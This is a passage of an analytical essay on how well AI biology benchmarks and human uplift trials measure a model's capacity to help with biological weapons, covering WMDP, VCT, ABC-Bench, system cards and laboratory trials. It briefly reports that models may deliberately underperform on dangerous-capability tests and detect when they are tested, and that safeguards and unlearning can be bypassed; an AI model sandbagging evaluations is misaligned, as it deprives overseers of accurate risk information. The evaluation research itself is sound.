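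In their worked example, the safe task is to design a way of making a harmless protein from mail-order materials, and the dangerous one is to plan how to acquire materials that could be used in a weapon. The similarity comes out at 0.78. They then estimate the chance that the safe task is a valid proxy:

P(valid) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(0.75 + 1.59 × similarity))

This gives an 88% chance that the task is valid, but even a task with a similarity of zero would have a 68% chance, and one with a similarity of 1 would have a 91% chance. Vaccaro and colleagues assumed the two constants for illustration, so the 88% is not evidence about this pair of tasks or any other.

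The similarity formula also needs work. Researchers can give the 18 features different weights, but as printed, doubling all the weights halves the similarity between the same two tasks. That is easy to correct, but deciding which features matter is harder. The two tasks in the example differ by no more than 0.2 on any of the 14 features unrelated to risk, and by 0.4 to 0.6 on the four risk features, such as how far the harm could spread. A safe task has to differ from a dangerous one in risk, but that difference may have little to do with how hard either task is to carry out.

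The required standard of prediction is unclear too. The main text suggests that the safe task should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks. The appendix requires only a correlation of 0.25, which explains about 6% of the variation (0.25²). A proxy that just meets the weaker standard seems to explain far too little to support a decision about releasing a model.

The most useful part of the proposal is that it requires evidence of predictive power first. If success at growing one harmless microbe predicted success at growing several others, an evaluator would have some reason to expect it to predict success with a dangerous one. If it did not, arguing about how similar the tasks looked would be pointless. Going from safe tasks to the dangerous one would still be an inference, much like assuming that a surrogate that worked for several drugs will work for the next.

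### What carries over from contact tracing

Phone location failed partly because it was measured coarsely and partly because it left out some of the conditions for infection, and benchmarks have the same two faults. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly has a standard error of four percentage points, so another model that scores 84 may be no better. Only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. More questions would reduce this error, just as better sensors would reduce the error in a phone's position.

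No number of written questions would show whether someone can carry out a laboratory procedure, just as better location data would not have shown the wall between two flats. If a conclusion would still be wrong after a million similar questions, evaluators need a different kind of test.

The comparison weakens once developers can train a model towards the test. The virus did not adapt to the NHS app's risk formula. The nearest parallel is a person who leaves their phone in a drawer to avoid quarantine, which reduces recorded contact but not exposure. Developers can change scores on a much larger scale, sometimes unintentionally. Bean and colleagues point out that when a benchmark is popular, researchers keep the techniques that happen to do well on it, so scores rise faster than the underlying ability.

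Developers may instead be under pressure to lower scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, since a low score makes a model easier to release. Vaccaro and colleagues add that a model may deliberately underperform when tested. Even if neither happens, the relation between score and danger may change with each new model. The NHS app's score, by contrast, continued to predict infections through several waves of the epidemic.

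A phone app did not need to be tested for differences in its users' skill, because catching a virus takes no skill and the phone only had to be present. But a model can help someone cause harm only if that person can use it. Two people with the same model may get very different results, and either may improve with practice, so uplift from a model could grow after its release even if its benchmark score stays the same. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want trials to compare people alone, the model alone, and people using the model.

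The most serious difference is that mass harm is too rare to calibrate a benchmark against. When harm is common, researchers can use a benchmark to estimate its cost. Yu and colleagues estimate that copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo might cost a medium-sized platform roughly $10,000 a year. They multiply the benchmark failure rate (0.6%) by the share of queries that try to get round a model's safeguards (about 1%), the share of violations that lead to legal action (0.2%), the number of queries a year (3.6 million) and the typical damages (about $31,600). Each factor is uncertain, but researchers can look up copyright lawsuits and the damages courts award.

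No such records exist for the equivalent factors in an engineered epidemic, and an absence of disasters is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose companies had released 300 models and none had led to mass harm. If each release carried the same independent risk p, the chance of seeing no disaster would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which stays above 5% as long as p is less than about 1%. The record would therefore be compatible with a risk of nearly one in 100 per release, which is far too high for an event that could kill thousands of people. The releases are also not independent, and a good record among weak models is poor evidence about a stronger one.

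## What biology benchmarks measure

Evaluators have to judge biology benchmarks largely by their contents, because there is no record of attacks to check them against. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) recommends measuring five abilities separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, carrying out physical work and recovering from failure. The best-known benchmarks cover mostly the first three, using written questions and computer exercises.

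### Textbook facts, planted errors and failed experiments

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Epoch AI thinks many of these questions resemble a science quiz more than a real task. This may be because WMDP was designed to help researchers with *unlearning*, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. Factual questions suit that purpose because researchers can check whether a model's score on hazardous topics falls while its score on ordinary biology stays the same.

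A high score on WMDP, as on any test of textbook knowledge, is only weak evidence of uplift. A low score after unlearning can also mislead, because the knowledge may be easy to restore. Chan and colleagues describe a similar problem with Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, but other researchers then trained it further and gave it a modest ability with such viruses.

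*LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) criticised most science tests for measuring knowledge, and introduced 2,457 questions in eight categories about the tasks that researchers do. The benchmark comes from FutureHouse, an organisation that wants to automate scientific research. A model may have to interpret a figure, work with a DNA sequence or find a fault in a laboratory procedure, usually by choosing from several answers. The questions cover biology in general, not dangerous biology.

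In ProtocolQA, one part of LAB-Bench, models must find errors planted in published procedures. Epoch AI doubts that these errors resemble those people make in practice. It also points out that an attacker could get the correct procedures, because they are public.

The second objection is strong, but the test still has some value. A novice with the correct procedure may misread it or skip a step, and a model that notices the error could help. To get that help, however, the novice would have to describe accurately what he did, including the mistake he has not noticed, whereas ProtocolQA gives the model a written protocol that already contains the mistake.

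The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), built by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is closer to laboratory work. Each question describes a problem with a virology experiment, often with an image, and the model has to work out what matters. The writers aimed for questions that people could not answer by searching the internet, and many depend on tacit knowledge. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. According to Chan and colleagues, the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%.

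The experts' score is low partly because a question counts as right only if one selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Suppose each question has five statements. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). At 85% per statement, the score is about 44% (0.85⁵), so a modest advantage on each statement can double the score. A score of 22% is still well above chance, because random guessing would be right only about 3% of the time (1 in 32), compared with 25% on a question with four options and one answer.

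In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai notes that the VCT measures only how a model answers a single question, without any follow-up. In a real project, a person would try the advice and come back with another result. VCT questions also include the information the model needs, while a novice may not know which details to mention.

### Shortcuts

A model can sometimes find the right answer through a shortcut, such as noticing that correct options tend to be longer. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's latest flagship model scored about 61% on both the VCT and a newer version that is harder to answer through shortcuts. This suggests that its VCT score doesn't depend heavily on the shortcuts the newer version removed, although the two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty.

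Tests that use DNA sequences can have a different kind of shortcut. DNA has four chemical letters, A, C, G and T, and species differ in how often they use them. Suppose a program must identify which of two bacterial species a stretch of 1,000 letters comes from, and G and C make up 40% of one species' DNA and 60% of the other's. If the letters were independent, the share of G and C in a stretch that long would typically differ from the species' average by only about 1.5 percentage points. The program could then be right almost every time by counting letters, without using any information about what the genes do.

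Test-makers can check for this by running such a program on their own questions. If the program does as well as the AI model, a high score is no evidence that the model understands biology. They can then choose sequences with similar proportions of each letter, although the model may find another statistical pattern.

### ABC-Bench and the robot

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, tested agents, which are models that can use software and work through a task in many steps. The benchmark has three tasks, all in silico:

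- **Fragment Design:** design short pieces of DNA that a commercial supplier can make and that a standard laboratory technique can join.
- **Screening Evasion:** get a DNA order past the kind of software that suppliers use to detect dangerous sequences.
- **Liquid Handling Robot:** write code for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA.

A program checks whether the designs meet the requirements, or whether the code runs and moves the right amounts of liquid. For comparison, Liu and colleagues paid biologists $200 for each task they finished, with a limit of five hours. The biologists had PhDs in relevant fields or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years' experience with Python. Between 9 and 13 of them took each task, and they averaged 0.33 on Fragment Design, 0.22 on Screening Evasion and 0.20 on the robot task. On each task, every agent that attempted it did better than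 the median biologist.

This comparison probably overstates the models' advantage in biology, because some of the experts' mistakes were programming errors. Programming matters when a robot does the work, but much less when a person does it by hand. The scores also exclude refusals, so Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on Fragment Design even though it refused more than half of the attempts.

The researchers also tested the robot task in a real laboratory, which few benchmark designers do. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote code for the robot using a kit's instructions and photographs of the equipment. A human assistant told the model where the ingredients were, ran its code and passed back any error messages. The model succeeded in all three experiments, and sequencing confirmed that the robot had joined the DNA correctly.

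The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect this was because it did not always check its work in the simulator, while in the laboratory experiment the human assistant kept returning errors until the code ran. The benchmark may therefore understate what a model can do with a little help. But three successes are limited evidence, since a method that works only 37% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time (0.37³). The experiment also used an ordinary commercial kit, with working equipment and a person to operate it.

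| Test | What the model receives | What earns a mark | Main ability covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | A multiple-choice question on a hazardous subject | The correct option | Recalling information |
| LAB-Bench | A question, sometimes with a figure, sequence or procedure | Usually the correct option | Research tasks on paper |
| VCT | A problem with a virology experiment, often with an image | All the correct statements and no others | Troubleshooting in one exchange |
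| ABC-Bench | A task and software tools | A design or program that passes automatic checks | Designing DNA and automating its assembly |

Liu and colleagues say their three tasks do not cover every step towards a hazardous DNA sequence. They hope future benchmarks will cover more steps, so that evaluators can estimate a model's chance of completing the whole chain. But even separate tests of every step could give the wrong estimate, because the steps are not independent.

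### Hands, materials and the next experiment

Epoch AI uses the term *somatic* tacit knowledge for the physical skill that written tests leave out, such as handling a sample without contaminating it. It thinks sceptics may overstate how much a lack of this skill limits attackers, because expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above the other obstacles. Written questions can test tacit knowledge that isn't physical, and many VCT questions do. Measuring physical skill requires trials in which people do laboratory work.

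The benchmarks also assume that the necessary materials and equipment are available. Epoch AI cites virologists who say a suitable laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. If they are right, a model could answer every question correctly and still be of little use to someone without a laboratory. It could be much more useful to one of the many people who already work in one. The same score can therefore indicate different levels of danger depending on who has the model.

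Long projects also require deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this with 20 decisions from real work in drug discovery and genomics. (LabBench is a different test from LAB-Bench.) For each decision, the agent received the laboratory's records up to that point and chose the next step. The researchers scored each answer on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

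The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist could supply the hint, but a novice probably could not. The numbers are rough because each agent tried each task only once. A good scientist might also have chosen a different experiment from the one the laboratory chose. Still, the result is a reason not to treat success in troubleshooting as evidence that a model could direct a project.

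### Eight developers and a one-sided test

In June 2025, Epoch AI reviewed what eight developers had published about their biological risk tests. Automatically graded benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic described ten tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for its models o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind and Meta published less. As far as Epoch AI knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about such tests.

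Outsiders often could not tell what the other tests measured. In one Anthropic study, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The internet-only group scored 25%, and Anthropic said that a fivefold increase would indicate significant additional risk. That would be a score of 125%, which is possible only if the scale goes above 100%, and Anthropic had not published the scale. Epoch AI accepts that some details could help attackers, but doubts that this risk explains why companies leave out something as harmless as the range of possible scores.

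*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found similar gaps when it checked three developers' reports against a list of what such reports should contain. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 relevant criteria for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of longer questions about biological risk. The report on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro met no more than 5 of 19 for any test.

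Even the well-documented benchmarks were nearly all *saturated*, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could barely distinguish between them. The VCT was the main exception in 2025. On most of the others, models had gone from scoring below the human experts to scoring well above them in about two years.

Saturation could mean that models have become dangerous, or only that the benchmarks were too easy. Epoch AI concluded that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, because someone making a weapon would need most of the knowledge in these tests. It concluded that a high score is ambiguous, because that person would also need much else.

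An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that one model in ten could seriously help a novice, that 95% of those models score highly on a benchmark, and that 60% of the others do too. After a low score, the probability that a model is dangerous falls from 10% to about 1.4%:

(0.1 × 0.05) ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.014

After a high score, it rises only to about 15%:

(0.1 × 0.95) ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.15

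If 95% of the harmless models also score highly, the probability stays at 10% whatever the score, and the benchmark is no more informative than the alerts on the Dublin tram.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can show a minimum level of ability but never a maximum. This is compatible with Epoch AI's seemingly opposite view, because the two concern different abilities. A high score shows that a model can answer the questions, but this may not be enough to help someone make a weapon. A low score is reassuring only if the testers have got the best performance they can from the model. In the example, if poor testing or deliberate underperformance made 30% of dangerous models score low, the probability of danger after a low score would be nearly 8%, not much below the original 10%.

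### Which questions still separate the models

An average score hides which questions a model can answer. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, addressed this with *item response theory*, a method that exam designers use to analyse individual questions. In a common version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

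P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its *discrimination*, which describes how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Researchers start with a table showing which models answered which questions correctly. They then look for the values of θ, a and b that best fit the table. A question is difficult if only the strongest models tend to get it right, whatever its writer thought.

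The invented figures below show the chances of success for an older model with ability 2 and a newer one with ability 3, when a is 1.

| Question | Difficulty b | Older model | Newer model | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | −2 | 98% | 99% | 1 point |
| Near the models' level | 2.5 | 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| Far too hard | 7 | 1% | 2% | 1 point |

Only the middle question separates the two models well. If a benchmark had 80 easy questions and 20 middle ones, the older model would score about 86% and the newer one about 92%. The benchmark would look almost saturated, even though the newer model did much better on the 20 questions that the older one usually failed.

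Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks in biology benchmarks were no longer informative, but that some difficult ones still distinguished between the models. Recent gains came mostly on difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

These gains are informative because a model without the relevant ability is less likely to score well on difficult tasks. In the earlier example, if 80% of dangerous models passed a harder test but only 20% of harmless ones did, the probability of danger after a pass would rise from 10% to about 31%, instead of 15%. However, the harder test would miss more of the dangerous models.

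This works only if the questions are hard for a relevant reason. A question may also be hard because it is badly worded or its official answer is wrong, and item response theory cannot always distinguish these flaws from relevant difficulty. The simple formula also assigns each model a single ability score, although a model might be good at reading images and bad at planning. The link between difficult tasks and real-world risk is still a theory, and the scores alone can't confirm it.

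### The tests of November 2026

Developers have begun to test some of what the older benchmarks leave out. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published on 6 November, introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which the model has to interpret raw data such as microscope images, instrument readings and photographs of bacterial colonies. According to *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech, OpenAI took the tasks from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes.

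Scientists publish figures that show a result clearly, but everyday lab work also includes failed experiments and conflicting observations. A model might therefore do well on published figures and badly on a novice's blurred photograph, and BioBasicsBench is more likely to reveal this weakness. However, its data come from a professional laboratory, where someone knew what to record and did the experiment competently enough to produce something worth interpreting.

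OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which followed on 17 November, separates the biology tests into those for the company's "High" threshold, those for its more serious "Critical" threshold, and others only for information. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for biology and chemistry. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on the High tests and slightly better overall on the Critical ones. The card also reports more signs that the model detected when it was being tested. Mowshowitz worried that it might be underperforming on purpose, though more out of general suspicion than because of these scores.

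SecureBio's results were similarly mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the VCT, but lower on a test of molecular biology and another of highly specialised knowledge. In a harder version of the screening task, a variant without safeguards scored 69.8%, compared with 72.8% for its predecessor. SecureBio saw no sudden jump in biological ability. It leaves refusals out of its benchmark scores, so they measure what the model can do, not how much help an ordinary user would get.

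Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several newer tests for research abilities that multiple-choice questions miss. For one of them, Bio-Probe, seven academics supplied 21 unpublished experimental results, and the model estimated the probability that an experiment would support a given hypothesis. The answers are unlikely to be in the model's training data, and they come from experiments rather than a question-writer's opinion. But 21 results are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If each counted as one question and a model got 15 right, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 50% and 86%.

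In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent a method for a prediction problem, such as predicting how stable a protein will be. OpenAI scores the method's accuracy and novelty separately, which makes sense because a method can have either one without the other. The company hopes the benchmark will be a proxy for scientific creativity, since a creative model might find dangerous lines of research that nobody had thought to test for. Doing well at computational biology is still far from making a weapon.

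The test by Sequitur Research comes closest to a complete project. In a simulated laboratory, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a way to check the results, which would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. It had to operate instruments, handle samples and recover from mistakes without further instructions. Unlike the VCT, this test covers long projects and recovery from failure.

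The simulation assumed an advanced and well-resourced facility, and its designers had to decide in advance what could go wrong. Because the model works without human help, the simulation is also a better test of automation than of uplift to a novice. OpenAI has not set a score at which the result would be worrying, so for now the test is useful mainly for comparing models.

OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would suggest new biological threats. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate a non-specialist who would not know what to ask for. The experts reported that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". This is fairly reassuring about a novice who relies on the model for ideas, but much less so about a specialist who has their own ideas and needs help only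 with the details.

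## Trials that compare test scores with people doing the work

A benchmark score describes how a model performs alone on questions someone else has written. Two studies published in February 2026 measured people instead. One gave novices written and computer tasks like those in benchmarks, and the other put novices in a laboratory for eight weeks. In both, some participants could use AI models while the rest had only the internet, so both measured uplift. The studies used several of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but their results were very different.

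### Novices answering expert questions

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, from subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47, who had scientific or technical training and could program, usually did one long computer task each, with or without AI. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, including the VCT, LAB-Bench and ABC-Bench, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

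Average accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while expert virologists had averaged 22%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, and experts scored 31.0%. AI users beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the fourth, about molecular biology, experts scored 32.5% and AI users scored 25.3%.

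The comparison with experts favors the novices, who had up to an hour and a half for each of these tasks, while experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Both groups of novices had the extra time, so it does not explain the gap between them.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where participants scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. The researchers had given all participants the most important scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. On ABC-Bench's screening task, both groups scored zero.

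The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them: 49.2% against 25.3% in molecular biology, and 60.5% against 42.2% on LAB-Bench. Many novices would have scored higher by copying a model's answer. Most of them (83%) tried to check what the models told them, but checking helps only if a person can recognise the right answer, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. In these cases the model's own score overstated how well a novice could do with its help.

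Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was an exception. Novices with AI scored 27.8% on it, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants had found some of the questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early.

The results on written questions come from only ten people, most of them staff paid by the hour. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they may have used AI better than an ordinary novice would. Everyone also knew whether they could use AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

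Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of AI users gave no sign of difficulty getting around the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards did little to hinder dangerous use. The figure relies largely on what participants chose to write in their notes, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. When the researchers ran four models alone on the long virology task, two refused most or all requests.

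### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. Active Site recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biology or a related science. The researchers assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

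The participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, but gave no instructions beyond safety training and the goal of each task, so participants had to work out what to do and which of the available materials they needed. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

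The trial had five tasks, all using low-risk materials, that together resembled the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, registered before the trial began, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Rate with AI ÷ rate without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
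| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

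The trial was too small for success rates this low. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. They later calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

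AI users did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, though it fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of AI users succeeded in growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the others, and this difference was significant. AI users also finished that task about six days sooner on average. The researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks, so a single significant result could be due to chance.

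The AI group also led at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account, gives 16 of 17.) This suggests that AI helped people get started and make progress. But the 21 results are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a group that starts ahead will tend to lead at later steps too.

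Active Site calls the separate tasks "less direct proxies" for end-to-end success, and the trial shows how poor such proxies can be. Multiplying the three success rates, as if the tasks were independent, predicts that about 1% of people without AI and 2% of AI users would finish. More people than that finished in both groups, and the completion rate was lower with AI than without it. The tasks were not independent, because the same people tended to succeed at several of them and nobody could start on the virus without first growing cells.

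Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in skill between people. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), even though the AI group had done slightly worse on them. The estimate is above 1 because the model also uses results from the tasks where AI users did better. That is reasonable if AI helps in a similar way across tasks, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it carries less weight than the measure they had registered.

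### Why 4.16 cannot be divided by 1.42

The 4.16 from the written and computer tasks and the 1.42 from the laboratory are different kinds of ratio, so dividing the first by the second does not show that tests exaggerate uplift about threefold.

| Figure | 95% interval | Kind of ratio | What it compares |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 4.16 | 2.63–6.87 | Odds ratio | Accuracy on written and computer tasks |
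| 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 | Risk ratio | Shares of people who completed all three core tasks |
| 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 | Risk ratio from a statistical model | Predicted success on a typical laboratory task |

A risk ratio divides one success rate by another. An odds ratio first divides each group's chance of success by its chance of failure:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

An accuracy of 5% gives odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053, and an accuracy of 17% gives 0.17 ÷ 0.83, or 0.205. The odds are about four times as high, but accuracy is only about three and a half times as high. The two ratios are close when success is rare and diverge as it becomes common. For growing cells, the risk ratio was 1.25, while the odds ratio from the same counts is 1.79.

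Even if both figures were risk ratios, the starting rates would make them hard to compare. Without AI, novices were right about 5% of the time on the written and computer tasks, so their accuracy could in principle have risen twentyfold. In the laboratory, 55% of people grew cells without AI, so that rate could have risen at most 1.8-fold. The success rate at growing cells was about 14 percentage points higher with AI, slightly more than the average gain of about 12 points in Zhang and colleagues' study. Growing cells was AI's best result in the laboratory, so it would be wrong to judge the trial by that task alone, but the comparison shows that the size of the gap depends heavily on whether one uses ratios or percentage points.

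The ratios also describe different events. One concerns answers that took a novice hours at most, and the other a person finishing a practical task over several weeks. Half of Hong and colleagues' participants were studying biology or a related science, whereas the people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions had mostly studied the humanities or social sciences.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, say that uplift studies are hard to compare because they define novices, threats and scoring differently. Their study, by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tested planning, a stage between answering questions and doing laboratory work. People with a little scientific education wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either a model or internet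 search, and experts scored the plans. Plans written with the model sometimes received expert-level ratings for instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over internet search only for radiological attacks. High ratings for instruction were therefore an unreliable sign of uplift, even when the task was only to write a plan.

A better check on benchmarks would use several models with different scores and test whether people do better in the laboratory with the higher-scoring ones. The NHS app could be checked in a similar way because it gave each contact a graded risk score. Hong and colleagues let people switch freely between models, so their trial only compares having AI with not having it. It can show that high benchmark scores coincided with little measurable benefit in mid-2025, but not whether an extra ten points makes a novice more likely to succeed.

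### What forecasters had expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before anyone knew them. The survey shows roughly how much practical help informed people expected from models that were already doing well on benchmarks.

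| | Completed core tasks, internet only | Completed core tasks, with AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate. Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual rates, mainly because they overestimated the novices. Their median forecast with AI was only 1.3 times their median forecast without it, compared with 2 times for the superforecasters, so they expected a smaller proportional benefit from AI. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups could also be due to chance, and Parry and colleagues found none of them statistically significant.

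The researchers running the trial had also been too optimistic. They had used pilot simulations to plan it and assumed that 58.5% of people without AI would assemble the DNA, but only 18% did. The pilot was a poor proxy for the full trial on this task, though its figure for growing cells (53%) was almost exactly right.

The forecasters had also estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or by attack, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After learning the trial's result, 65 of them answered again. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 lowering their estimate, 30 keeping it the same and 9 raising it. That seems a sensible reaction to a trial in which nine of 153 people succeeded. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%. The imagined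 fivefold increase in laboratory success therefore roughly doubled their original estimate, presumably because they thought that much else would still have to go wrong.

### A proxy inside the trial

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the trial's records to find out why AI had helped so little. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrated on the DNA task, the only one of the five in which the AI group did worse. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and decide how to join them. Both choices can be made on paper, so one would expect a language model to help.

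The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to produce the right DNA, so it looked as though nearly everyone had known what to do and most had failed at the practical work.

But a request counted as correct if it included the right pieces, even if it also included several wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' notebooks and found that many had used the wrong pieces, so they recounted based on what each person used in their last attempt.

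| Stage reached by the AI group | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Assigned to use AI | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Produced the right DNA | 12 | 41% |

The request flagged all 33 people who used the right pieces, so it had perfect sensitivity as a proxy for using them. But it also flagged 23 people who did not use them, so its positive predictive value was only 59%. Participants could pass by asking for more than they needed, much as a tracing app can find every exposed person by warning everyone.

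The new count changes the explanation for the failures. On the original count, only 21% of the people who had chosen correctly (12 of 56) succeeded at the practical stage, compared with 41% (12 of 29) on the new count. The transcripts showed that the models had often given wrong advice, which was not apparent from the original count. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better.

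If all 60 people who requested materials had made both choices correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 AI users (32%) would have produced the right DNA, compared with 18% of those without AI. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly were likely to be more able or more careful than the rest, and those who chose wrongly might have failed at the practical stage anyway. For this reason, Rodriguez and colleagues say that success at the practical stage could be "as high as" 41%.

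The reanalysis covered only the AI group. Only slightly more people succeeded without AI, so they must also have gone wrong at some stage, even with no chatbot to mislead them. The reanalysis shows that the models failed to help with a step where they should have been useful, but not that their advice was worse than what people found on the internet.

The reanalysis also helps explain why two studies that used many of the same models had such different results. On ABC-Bench's Fragment Design task, which also involves choosing pieces of DNA, Zhang and colleagues' participants averaged 78% with AI and 17% without. They could all program, and they had a carefully written question to paste into the model. Laboratory participants had to write their own question and know which facts to include. The tasks differed in other ways, but part of the gap between test and laboratory results seems to come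 from how novices describe the problem, before any practical work begins.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

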